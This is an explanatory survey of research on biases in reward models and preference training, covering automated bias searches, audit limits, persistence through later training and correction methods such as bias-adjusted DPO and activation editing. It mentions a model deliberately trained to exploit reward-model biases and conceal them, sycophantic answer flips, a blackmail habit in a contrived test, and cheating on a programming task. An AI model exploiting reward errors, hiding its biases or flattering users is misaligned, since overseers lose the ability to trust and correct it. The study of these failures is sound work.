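A list of suspected attributes includes only those researchers have already thought of. Wang and colleagues automated the search for others, using only a reward model's inputs and scores. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests attributes that might explain the high ones. The software tests each attribute on counterfactual pairs and keeps those that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then proposes variations on the remaining attributes, and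 the process repeats.

In one run, the search began with a typing error in a single sampled answer. The software first tested spelling mistakes, which the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, scored lower. It then tested repeated words, followed by extra spaces between words. The model gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces, and the final version of the attribute was three spaces between words. This preference appeared mainly in conversational prompts that called for plain text. A list of suspected biases written in advance would probably not have included it.

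Other findings matter more to users. On questions about invented events, the reward model scored answers 2.5 points higher if they contained made-up but plausible details, but the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

The researchers searched 20 topics and took 17 candidate biases from seven of them to a final test on new prompts. Ten passed, meaning the reward model clearly favoured the attribute and the judge clearly preferred answers without it. To estimate what the search might miss, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model and checked whether the first step suggested the right attribute. It worked best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others did not, and it often missed the attribute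 when almost none or almost all of them had it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A larger limitation comes from how the search defines a bias. It keeps only attributes on which the reward model and the judge disagree, so it cannot find a bias they share. If the judge favored flattering answers as much as the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the search would reject flattery as a candidate. Having people judge a random sample of the rejected candidates would be an inexpensive way to check for shared biases. Other researchers search without a judge by scoring every possible one-word answer to a question, though such short answers are unlike those in normal use.

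### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit that finds no bias may have missed one too small to detect. With 100 counterfactual pairs, a result of 50% has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%, so a reward model that prefers bullets 60% of the time, as in the running example, could easily pass. With 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to about 47% to 53%. Opposite preferences on different topics can also cancel out in the average, so the auditor should report results for each type of prompt.

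A larger audit does not help if its judges have the same skew as the original annotators. If the company in the example hired its auditors through the same channels, they would again choose bullets 60% of the time, and the biased reward model would match them perfectly. The judges need to resemble the users, even if nobody could afford to recruit the original annotators that way.

A test result applies only to the attributes, prompts and model version tested. A later correction can move a bias from a tested attribute to an untested one. Further training can change the assistant while the reward model stays the same, so an auditor should repeat the output tests on the version that users will receive.

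An assistant might not reveal its learned biases when asked. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar model on which others can test their audit methods. Because these models were trained to conceal their biases, they are not evidence that ordinary assistants do so. But their biases are known, so if an audit method misses them, it offers little reassurance when it finds nothing in another model.

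## Whether further training removes a bias

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant uses bullets in 88% of its answers, as in the earlier example, although its users slightly prefer prose. The developer may hope that training already planned for other reasons, such as training on a new batch of preference data or on programming, will remove this bias without extra work.

Whether further training removes a bias depends partly on where the bias came from. The habit of using bullets came from preference data, so better preference data could replace the faulty choices. Other biases come from the text used in pretraining, and preference data would have to override what the model learned from it. Most experiments concern biases from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the bullet habit.

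### How much preference data it takes to override pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the original model's values survive training on preference pairs.

The researchers used exhaustive token search, which finds a reward model's highest-scoring one-token answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by having the model score every token in its vocabulary. In an earlier study with this method, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love".

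To see whether this pattern was general, the team tested ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, all built on Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the scores the models gave to words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. The dictionary includes agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

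When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was relative, since both families ranked communion words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

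The pretrained language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction or preference training. Christian and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned versions of the two families. The formula behind DPO implies that the reward that would turn one model into another is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The team calculated this ratio for every token, giving little weight to tokens that neither model would use. In all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

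#### Training on identical data

The ten public models differed in size and training data, so the team also trained its own models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies and then stayed about the same.

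Each step used 16 pairs, so the first 4,000 steps covered about 64,000 pairs. The gap therefore stopped narrowing before the reward models had seen every pair once. Most of the remaining 5,600 steps repeated earlier pairs, so this run shows that repetition didn't help, but provides little evidence about the effect of new pairs.

Researchers tested whether further training removes the bias by training on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. Training on more pairs narrowed the gap, while the choice of dataset made little difference.

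| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | Smaller than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | Mostly closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, public models trained with another method | over 630,000 | Large |

Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap did not narrow on the Skywork data. The public models in the last row are harder to interpret. Their developers kept the part of the network that predicts the next word and added a term to the loss to preserve the model's ability to write text. This may also have preserved the model's values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few for ordinary reward model training. Christian and colleagues say that determining the method's role needs a more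 targeted experiment.

When training closes the gap between two reward models, the scores they converge on may themselves be biased. During training, the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" while the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", so the data moved the two models' scores closer together. A reward model that no longer has its base model's biases depends more heavily on its annotators' judgments.

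These results come from one-word answers and small models. The team also trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and training all the weights might change more.

#### The same pattern in assistants

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar in assistants. They asked models what a speaker would say about things like a friend's bad cake. A person who wants to be both honest and kind may call it "not amazing". A statistical model of polite speech uses many such choices to estimate how much weight the speaker gives to informing the listener and how much to being kind.

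The team trained Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets with two methods, which gave eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data gave more weight to kindness than those trained on UltraFeedback, but Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama with either dataset and either method. The experiment may understate the effect of the data, because the team had trained each model to imitate the preferred answers before preference training began.

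### Which stage a bias comes from

Swapping the training data between models is one way to find the source of a bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate.

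Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. The score was 0.10 when they grouped the models by base and 0.03 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both scores are close to zero, so even the groups that shared a base overlapped a good deal. The two base models also differ in architecture, so pretraining text alone may not explain why their biases differ. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

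*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) points to a later stage for a different kind of bias. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", an irrelevant fact, or a set of worked examples with wrong answers. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue pointed to when it was included.

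In four of five model families, the pretrained model hardly ever flipped. Llama's pretrained model flipped 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the finished assistant. Public copies of OLMo-2 from each training stage show when this changed. Among questions the model answered correctly without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning came later, so OLMo-2's own preference training can't have caused this rise.

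The later stages didn't remove the tendency either. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated flips from correct answers. The direction after supervised fine-tuning was very similar to the one in the final model, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means identical). This evidence comes from one model's training history, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

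The result is good evidence that preference data doesn't cause all sycophancy, but preference data could still have contributed indirectly. Existing assistants often write the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and an assistant that learned from human choices to agree with users can write agreeable examples that later assistants are trained on. Something similar may have happened with Qwen, the exception among the five families. Its pretrained model flipped even more often than the finished assistant, and its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter and write some of the pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation that their comparison can't test.

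The studies by Itzhak and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues are compatible, because fine-tuning may make a model much more responsive to irrelevant details while the base model influences which details affect it most. Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another, so their grouping doesn't show how much fine-tuning increased that responsiveness in all of them.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only undergone pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both scored similarly on tests that included refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task, so later training apparently neither created nor removed most of these tendencies. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

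### Weak signal on the attribute

Preference training can't correct a bias unless the chosen and rejected answers differ in how much they show it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this by putting 550 questions to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at many points in training. The questions came from conversations in PRISM and covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

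Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models had picked up positions from the examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

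The team then did further preference training on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's data. They compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model, and with SimPO, which is similar to DPO but uses no reference model. The table shows how many percentage points the share of supportive answers changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
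|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is fair for some of them, but the two largest are more than half the size of the 38-point shift from supervised fine-tuning. The small changes for DPO also don't reflect a 10-point rise in the share of opposed answers on immigration and climate change. Preference training changed values less than supervised fine-tuning did, but it still changed some of them.

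The researchers suggest that standard preference data contain little information about values. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed more in tone, length or style. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO had hardly changed support with ordinary data, but when they labelled the supportive answers in these pairs as preferred, it raised support for immigration by 53 points in Llama 3 3B.

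#### A bias that the pairs do not mention

Some biases are even less visible in preference data. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) examined how models judge speakers of African American English without being told anyone's race. The researchers gave a model a sentence such as "He says '...'. He is", filled the gap with a tweet in either African American or Standard American English, and measured how likely the model was to continue with each of many personality traits or occupations. They call a difference in these likelihoods between the dialects a covert bias, and a difference that appears when the prompt names a racial group an overt bias.

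Llama 3 8B associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with the standard dialect. When tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, it also associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Training the model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with DPO and two other preference methods did not change the overall covert pattern much, although overt associations moved more. Using two other preference datasets, or making three passes over the data instead of one, did not remove the pattern either.

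Almost 75,000 of the examples were translated into African American English. Training on them strengthened the average association between the traits and the dialect, but the uneven pattern remained. This would be expected if both answers in a pair use the dialect and neither expresses a view of its speakers, because such data give the model more exposure to the dialect without showing which associations are wrong.

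Much longer training weakened one bias, but another appeared. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained far more extensively, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them with Standard American English.

#### Whether supervised fine-tuning fixes a bias in place

Barnhart and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" biases. They applied DPO to Llama 3 8B both directly and after supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, and compared how much the associations changed. For traits, using tweets with matched meanings, DPO alone made the traits about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to the standard dialect. With supervised fine-tuning first, the increase was about 5%.

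The average change was smaller in four of the six combinations of traits or jobs and prompt types, and larger in the other two. The spread of the changes is more informative, because increases for some traits cancel decreases for others when averaged. The spread fell by more than 80% in all six combinations, so associations moved much less after supervised fine-tuning.

This supports the finding for one model, one set of examples and LoRA training. It doesn't show that biases in particular became harder to change. DPO may have changed the fine-tuned model less in every respect, because a model that already answers questions well has less to learn from preference pairs. A researcher could test which explanation is right by training both versions on pairs that directly contradict the dialect bias and comparing how much each one changes.

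### The pull of the reference model

Even a clear signal in the preference data may not be enough to remove a bias. On the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues built to differ in values, PPO changed the model's support on immigration by at most 2 points, whichever side the labels favoured. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, and weakening it did let PPO move the model further. But the penalty can't be the only limit, because SimPO, which has no reference model and so no KL penalty, still raised support by only 15 points. SimPO largely stops updating the model on a pair once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

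DPO moved the model a long way towards the position it already favoured but only partway towards the opposite one. This fits the earlier calculation for agreement with false claims, where the same reward gap had much less effect when the reference model rarely agreed.

The choice of reference model becomes critical when a developer trains in several rounds. In the bullet example, the first round at an η of 5 raised bullets from 50% to 88%. The developer can base the next round's penalty on the original reference model or on the biased assistant. At the exact optimum, with η still at 5, the share of bullets after the second round would be:

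| Reward in the second round | Original reference model | Biased assistant as the new reference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, with a gap of −0.20 | 27% | 74% |
| No difference between bullets and prose | 50% | 88% |
| Same skew as before, with a gap of +0.41 | 88% | 98% |

If the biased assistant is the reference, one round of training with a fully corrected reward still leaves bullets in 74% of answers. A second round would reduce that to about 50%, and it would take a third to reach 27%. If the new reward doesn't depend on format, as might be the case with a reward for correct code, the share of answers with bullets doesn't change. In real training, a change in one behaviour can affect others, but the calculation shows why unrelated training is unlikely to remove a habit.

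Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, which may help explain why it changed the models' positions so quickly in *Value Drifts*. It can weaken a habit that the example answers lack, or strengthen one that they show.

The reward model can also pull the assistant toward the values of its starting model. Developers often build the assistant and the reward model from the same family of language models. The penalty then keeps the assistant close to its starting model, while a reward model with similar values scores its answers. Christian and colleagues point out that reducing the effect of the penalty addresses only half of this problem.

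### New data from a biased model

More preference data help only if they contain evidence against the bias. Suppose the company recruits a representative group of annotators and adds their judgements to the original 10,000, in which bullets won 60% of the time. The new annotators choose bullets 45% of the time. The company needs 20,000 new judgements to bring the combined share down to 50%, and 140,000 to bring it down to 46%. Discarding the old judgements would avoid this problem, but the model would also lose whatever else it had learned from them.

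The assistant's habits make such evidence scarcer. If it uses bullets in half of its answers and the company draws two answers independently, 50% of the pairs differ in format. If it uses bullets 88% of the time, 21% of the pairs differ, and at 98% only 4% do. At that rate, the company would have to collect over twelve times as many pairs as at 50% to get the same number of useful comparisons. Hahm and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they collected data repeatedly, because new pairs seldom contained a good answer without the unwanted word.

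A model can pick up habits from the model that wrote its example answers. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 project and varied which model had written the answers. One habit they studied was doubting that the year was really 2026. The trained model had this habit when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when it was trained on the project's original answers, which two other models had written.

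The researchers then dropped the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date, which had almost no effect on the habit. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the original ones removed it. Apparently the model could pick up the habit from the rest of Gemini's answers unless some examples showed the alternative behavior. The team found a similar contrast for blackmail in a highly contrived test, using prompts that involved role play. It has not established which features of the remaining answers produce the habits.

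Nobody has traced these habits to preference data. The experiment still matters for a developer who collects example answers from an assistant with a known bias, because removing the examples that openly show the bias may not be enough.

### Whether a bias learned from preferences survives

The studies above mostly examine how biases from earlier stages carry into preference training. The bullets cover whether later training removes a bias that preference training added.

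Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closest to testing whether further training removes a bias. They trained an assistant with 410 million parameters through four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers, trained a new reward model on them and optimised the assistant against it. A much larger reward model stood in for the annotators, so the team could measure whether the assistant had improved or had only learned to exploit errors in the smaller reward model, which is called over-optimisation.

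Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, but a small amount remained after four rounds. Restarting each round from the model before any preference training was reliable, but it limited how far the assistant could improve. When training instead continued from an earlier round's assistant, the new assistant often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. In these cases the team also measured the KL penalty from the earlier assistant, so the penalty discouraged changes to whatever it had already learned.

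Wolf and colleagues got much better results by combining the preference data from all rounds than by using only some of it. A developer with skewed data should be cautious about copying this, because the study used the same simulated annotator in every round, so the old labels were as good as the new ones. In the bullet example, keeping the old data would also keep the recruitment error.

In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning did not restore the variety that DPO had removed. This is another hint that further training may not remove a bias, although a loss of variety is different from a bias towards a particular attribute.

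None of these experiments tests this directly, because none trains a known bias into a model through human preferences and then measures it after unrelated training. Such a test need not be expensive, since *From Lists to Emojis* made a reward model favour bold type by adding only a few hundred pairs. A researcher could train one assistant against that reward model and another against a version without the added pairs, then give both the same further training in mathematics, programming and new preferences. The difference in how often they use bold type after each stage would show how much of the bias remained. Repeating the test with both choices of reference model would show how much of the remaining bias was due to the penalty.

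## Correcting a bias that has been identified

A developer who finds a bias usually has to correct it deliberately, because unrelated training is unlikely to remove it. Developers can do this by changing the preference data, the loss, the reward model's internal activations or its final score.

| Point of intervention | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Annotators' groups, new judgements or rewritten answers | It discards useful evidence along with the bias |
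| Loss | The preference data and a way to detect the attribute in each answer | It misses attributes nobody declared, or reverses the bias if it is too strong |
| Activations | The reward model's weights and pairs that isolate the attribute | It removes useful information that the model stores in the same place |
| Final score | The scores and a measure of the attribute | It treats useful and useless length alike |

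### Changing the data

Reweighting the data can correct an error in how annotators were recruited if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. Retraining the model on counterfactual pairs can weaken a preference that the model has but people don't.

Deleting pairs is riskier. Suppose the longer answer wins 73% of the comparisons in which one answer is clearly longer. To balance wins and losses, the developer would have to discard 46 of every 100 such pairs, all won by the longer answer. Some of those answers won because they contained something the user needed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bu and colleagues balanced lengths in the data. The correlation between reward and length fell, but so did overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

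### Bias-adjusted DPO

Instead of deleting biased choices, a developer can keep them and let the loss account for the bias. Ordinary DPO calculates a margin u for each pair, which is the chosen answer's implied score minus the rejected answer's, and minimises −log σ(u). Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term:

loss = −log σ(u + b × d)

Here b is the annotators' bias towards an attribute the developer has declared. The value of d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Training estimates b together with the assistant's weights. The finished assistant doesn't use b, so whatever part of the annotators' preferences training attributed to b does not affect its answers.

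The extra term changes how much the assistant learns from each pair. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with weight σ(−u − b × d). At the start of training u is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. In the bullet example, annotators choose bullets in 60% of the pairs that differ only in format, so the pull towards bullets is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the pull towards prose is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Setting b to 0.41 changes the weight to 0.4 for pairs where bullets were chosen and 0.6 for pairs where prose was chosen. Both pulls are then 0.24, so they cancel and the format stays as it was. When the two answers share the attribute, d is zero and the update is the same as in ordinary DPO.

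#### Choosing a target rate

The choices alone can't show how much of the 0.41 is bias, so the developer has to decide. By default, the assistant stays close to the reference model's rate, which is 50% bullets in this example. Training starts from the reference model with b at zero, and b has a much higher learning rate than the assistant, so it fits most of the annotators' preference first. The loss doesn't guarantee this. In one test, the method removed 93% of one bias and 84% of another, but quadrupling the assistant's learning rate reduced those shares to 72% and 55%.

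The developer can instead set a target rate t. If the reference model's rate is p, the score gap that the assistant should learn is

gap = (1/η) × [log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

Suppose the company wants bullets in 45% of answers, which is how often its users choose them in comparisons. With p at 50% and η at 5, the gap is −0.04. The gap and the bias b must still add up to 0.41, so b is 0.45.

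#### A planted bias towards names

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on a known bias by adding signatures to answers from UltraFeedback. They took the first names from published lists of names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. They simulated 60 annotators in three groups of 20. All three groups favoured women's names. Two groups favoured names associated with Black people, and the third slightly favoured names associated with white people.

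The table shows the probability that each model gave to the favoured names. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the large one 8 billion.

| Training | Women's names, small | Black-associated names, small | Women's names, large | Black-associated names, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
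| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| EM-DPO | 92.3% | 70.2% | not tested | not tested |

Bias-adjusted DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. After the team removed the signatures, a reward model scored the answers about as highly as those from ordinary DPO. The test favoured the method because the simulated annotators followed the formula that the method assumes.

The developer has to declare every relevant attribute. When the team declared only gender, the small model still gave Black-associated names a probability of 98.6%, and the method removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names. The model signed mostly with Black women's names, so the undeclared racial bias preserved most of the gender bias.

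The researchers also used a target rate to repair a model that ordinary DPO had already biased. They had the small model sign answers to new prompts, then swapped the names to make pairs. Each pair went into training twice, once with each version marked as chosen, so the labels favoured neither name. Only a fixed offset, b, moved the model towards the target rate. The offset given by the formula corrected too little, leaving rates of 74% for women's names and 75% for Black-associated names. After the team calibrated the offset, the rates averaged 50% and 47% over three runs.

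These percentages are probabilities over all 89 names, which can differ from what users see. In one calibrated run, 69% of the signatures the model wrote still had a Black woman's name. The usual sampling settings discard unlikely continuations, but they are less likely to discard the openings of these names because many begin with the same few letters. Developers should therefore also check a target rate on written answers.

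#### Real annotators and length

The second experiment used 30,847 judgements from MultiPref, whose 227 annotators chose the longer answer 73% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. In the table, the gap is the accuracy of each model's implied scores on those pairs minus their accuracy on the others, in percentage points.

| Training | Tokens, small model | Gap | Tokens, large model | Gap |
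|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO, a length penalty | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

Bias-adjusted DPO removed about half of the added length. The estimated bias was 0.69–0.81. A value of 0.99 would have treated every extra win by a longer answer as bias, so the method apparently attributed some of those wins to content. The small gaps suggest that the assistant's scores rely much less on length, but they don't prove that the remaining length is right.

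The method doesn't require records of who made each judgement, since one shared b worked about as well as a shared b with an adjustment for each annotator. Using a separate b for each annotator removed only 17% of the added length. Each estimate changed only when that annotator's judgements came up, so the average rose too slowly to keep the bias out of the assistant.

### Why methods for disagreement miss a shared bias

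Group-DRO and EM-DPO were designed for annotators who disagree. Group-DRO gives more weight to the group whose choices the model currently predicts worst, which helps if one group's preferences have been neglected. But if every group chooses the longer answer 73% of the time, reweighting the groups doesn't change that rate. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests, Group-DRO removed 4–18% of the shift in names and none of the added length.

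EM-DPO sorts annotators into types and trains a separate model for each. The version in this comparison then mixed the models so that no type lost too much. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type and left the bias towards women's names almost unchanged. But it reduced the bias towards Black-associated names, because one of the mixed models had the opposite bias. This partly balanced the names across answers, though each model was still biased.

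Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods, so the exact figures might change if the original code were used. The failure on a bias that annotators share is still expected, because their disagreements contain no information about it.

### How a length penalty can reverse a bias

R-DPO adds a fixed penalty per token to the DPO loss. At the strength in the table, 0.005, 100 extra tokens count for half a point. This penalty removed 77–89% of the added length, more than bias-adjusted DPO did, but the gap became negative. In a related run with the small model, the scores predicted only 46.9% of choices on the pairs that differed in length. Since annotators chose the longer answer in 73% of those pairs, accuracy below 50% suggests that the model had come to slightly favour the shorter one. Its answers were still longer than the reference model's, so a check of average length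 would not have revealed the reversal.

With the penalty strength set to 0.02, the value its developers had published, the same method shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. The small model's accuracy on pairs that differed in length was 28.7%, close to the 27% it would get by always choosing the shorter answer. The length-adjusted share of answers with Markdown was also higher, at 70% compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. A penalty that works on one dataset can therefore be far too strong on another.

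DPO calculates an answer's implied score by adding up a term for every token, so longer answers have more terms. SamPO samples the longer answer's terms so that both answers in a pair contribute the same number. On MultiPref, SamPO made the small model's answers even longer than ordinary DPO did. It removes the effect of length in the formula, but the annotators' preference for long answers remains in the data.

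### Changing the assumed rationality of annotators

Another possible adjustment is to change k, the assumed reliability of annotators in the formula σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))). The fitted score gap is log(p / (1 − p)) / k, where p is the share of annotators who choose A.

Lowering k for pairs that a developer distrusts can backfire if the problem is bias. In the bullet example, setting k to 0.5 for the format pairs doubles the gap in favour of bullets from 0.41 to 0.81, if training runs until the fit is complete. The gap grows because a lower k treats the choices as containing more random errors, which would have hidden part of a stronger preference. Halving k for every pair doubles all the gaps, just as doubling η would.

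The parameter k describes how noisy annotators are, while b describes the direction in which they lean. If some judgements on an attribute are doubtful and others are reliable, a lower k for the doubtful ones is useful because it gives the reliable ones more influence.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

If the developer has a finished reward model but not its training data, one option is to edit its activations. Just before it calculates a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a bias. For length, they average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then replace h with

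h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how strongly the answer points in that direction and α sets how much of it to remove. With α at 1, nothing remains along p. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, the edit lowers it by (p · h) × (w · p), so it has little effect when the reward model hardly used that direction. The method needs no retraining, and 500 examples are typically enough to find a direction.

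#### Length

The team tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a concise correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
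|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa had the familiar bias toward longer answers and could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones unless the correct one was longer. The edit removed the advantage it got from length, but could not add the mathematical ability it lacked.

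The four newer models had the opposite problem and often ranked a wrong answer above a correct but padded one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers had overcorrected, since they had trained these models on data selected to remove a preference for verbosity. People dislike padding too, so penalizing it is a bias only when the penalty outweighs correctness. Editing the activations clearly reduced the problem in three of the models, but the improvement in the fourth was too small to distinguish from chance.

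The direction of a length bias can also depend on the prompts. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the same newer models tended to score longer ones higher, and the edit slightly strengthened this tendency.

#### Uncertainty and position

To test how the models treated uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. A correct answer was 22.6 percentage points less likely to rank above an incorrect one when it began with this phrase. After the edit, the average penalty was close to zero. The edited models still tended to rate direct answers higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and they penalized the phrase less when they had not.

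In a related test on stated confidence, too strong a correction made one reward model worse. The test measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether it had identified the right answer. With α at 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. With α at 0.5, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The developer therefore has to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

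All five models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain places in a list. The edit greatly reduced this variation in DeBERTa but hardly changed it in some of the newer models in the multiple-choice tests.

#### Where the method fails

The method did not work for agreement with users. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer and added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured agreeing with it 24–63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this only with side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. These models apparently represent agreement with correct claims and agreement with false ones too similarly for one direction to separate them.

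Reward models can also prefer the style of particular language models, a bias that Fein and colleagues consider too complex for this method. They argue that style is hard to separate from content and varies from prompt to prompt. Across the five reward models, the correlation between an answer's score and how typical the answer was of a given language model averaged about 0.1, but it reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models.

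Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The edit did little harm in this test, though it did not improve the better reward models.

### Correcting the final score

The simplest intervention is to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, such as a fixed amount per token or a deduction for agreeing with a false claim. This doesn't require access to the reward model's weights.

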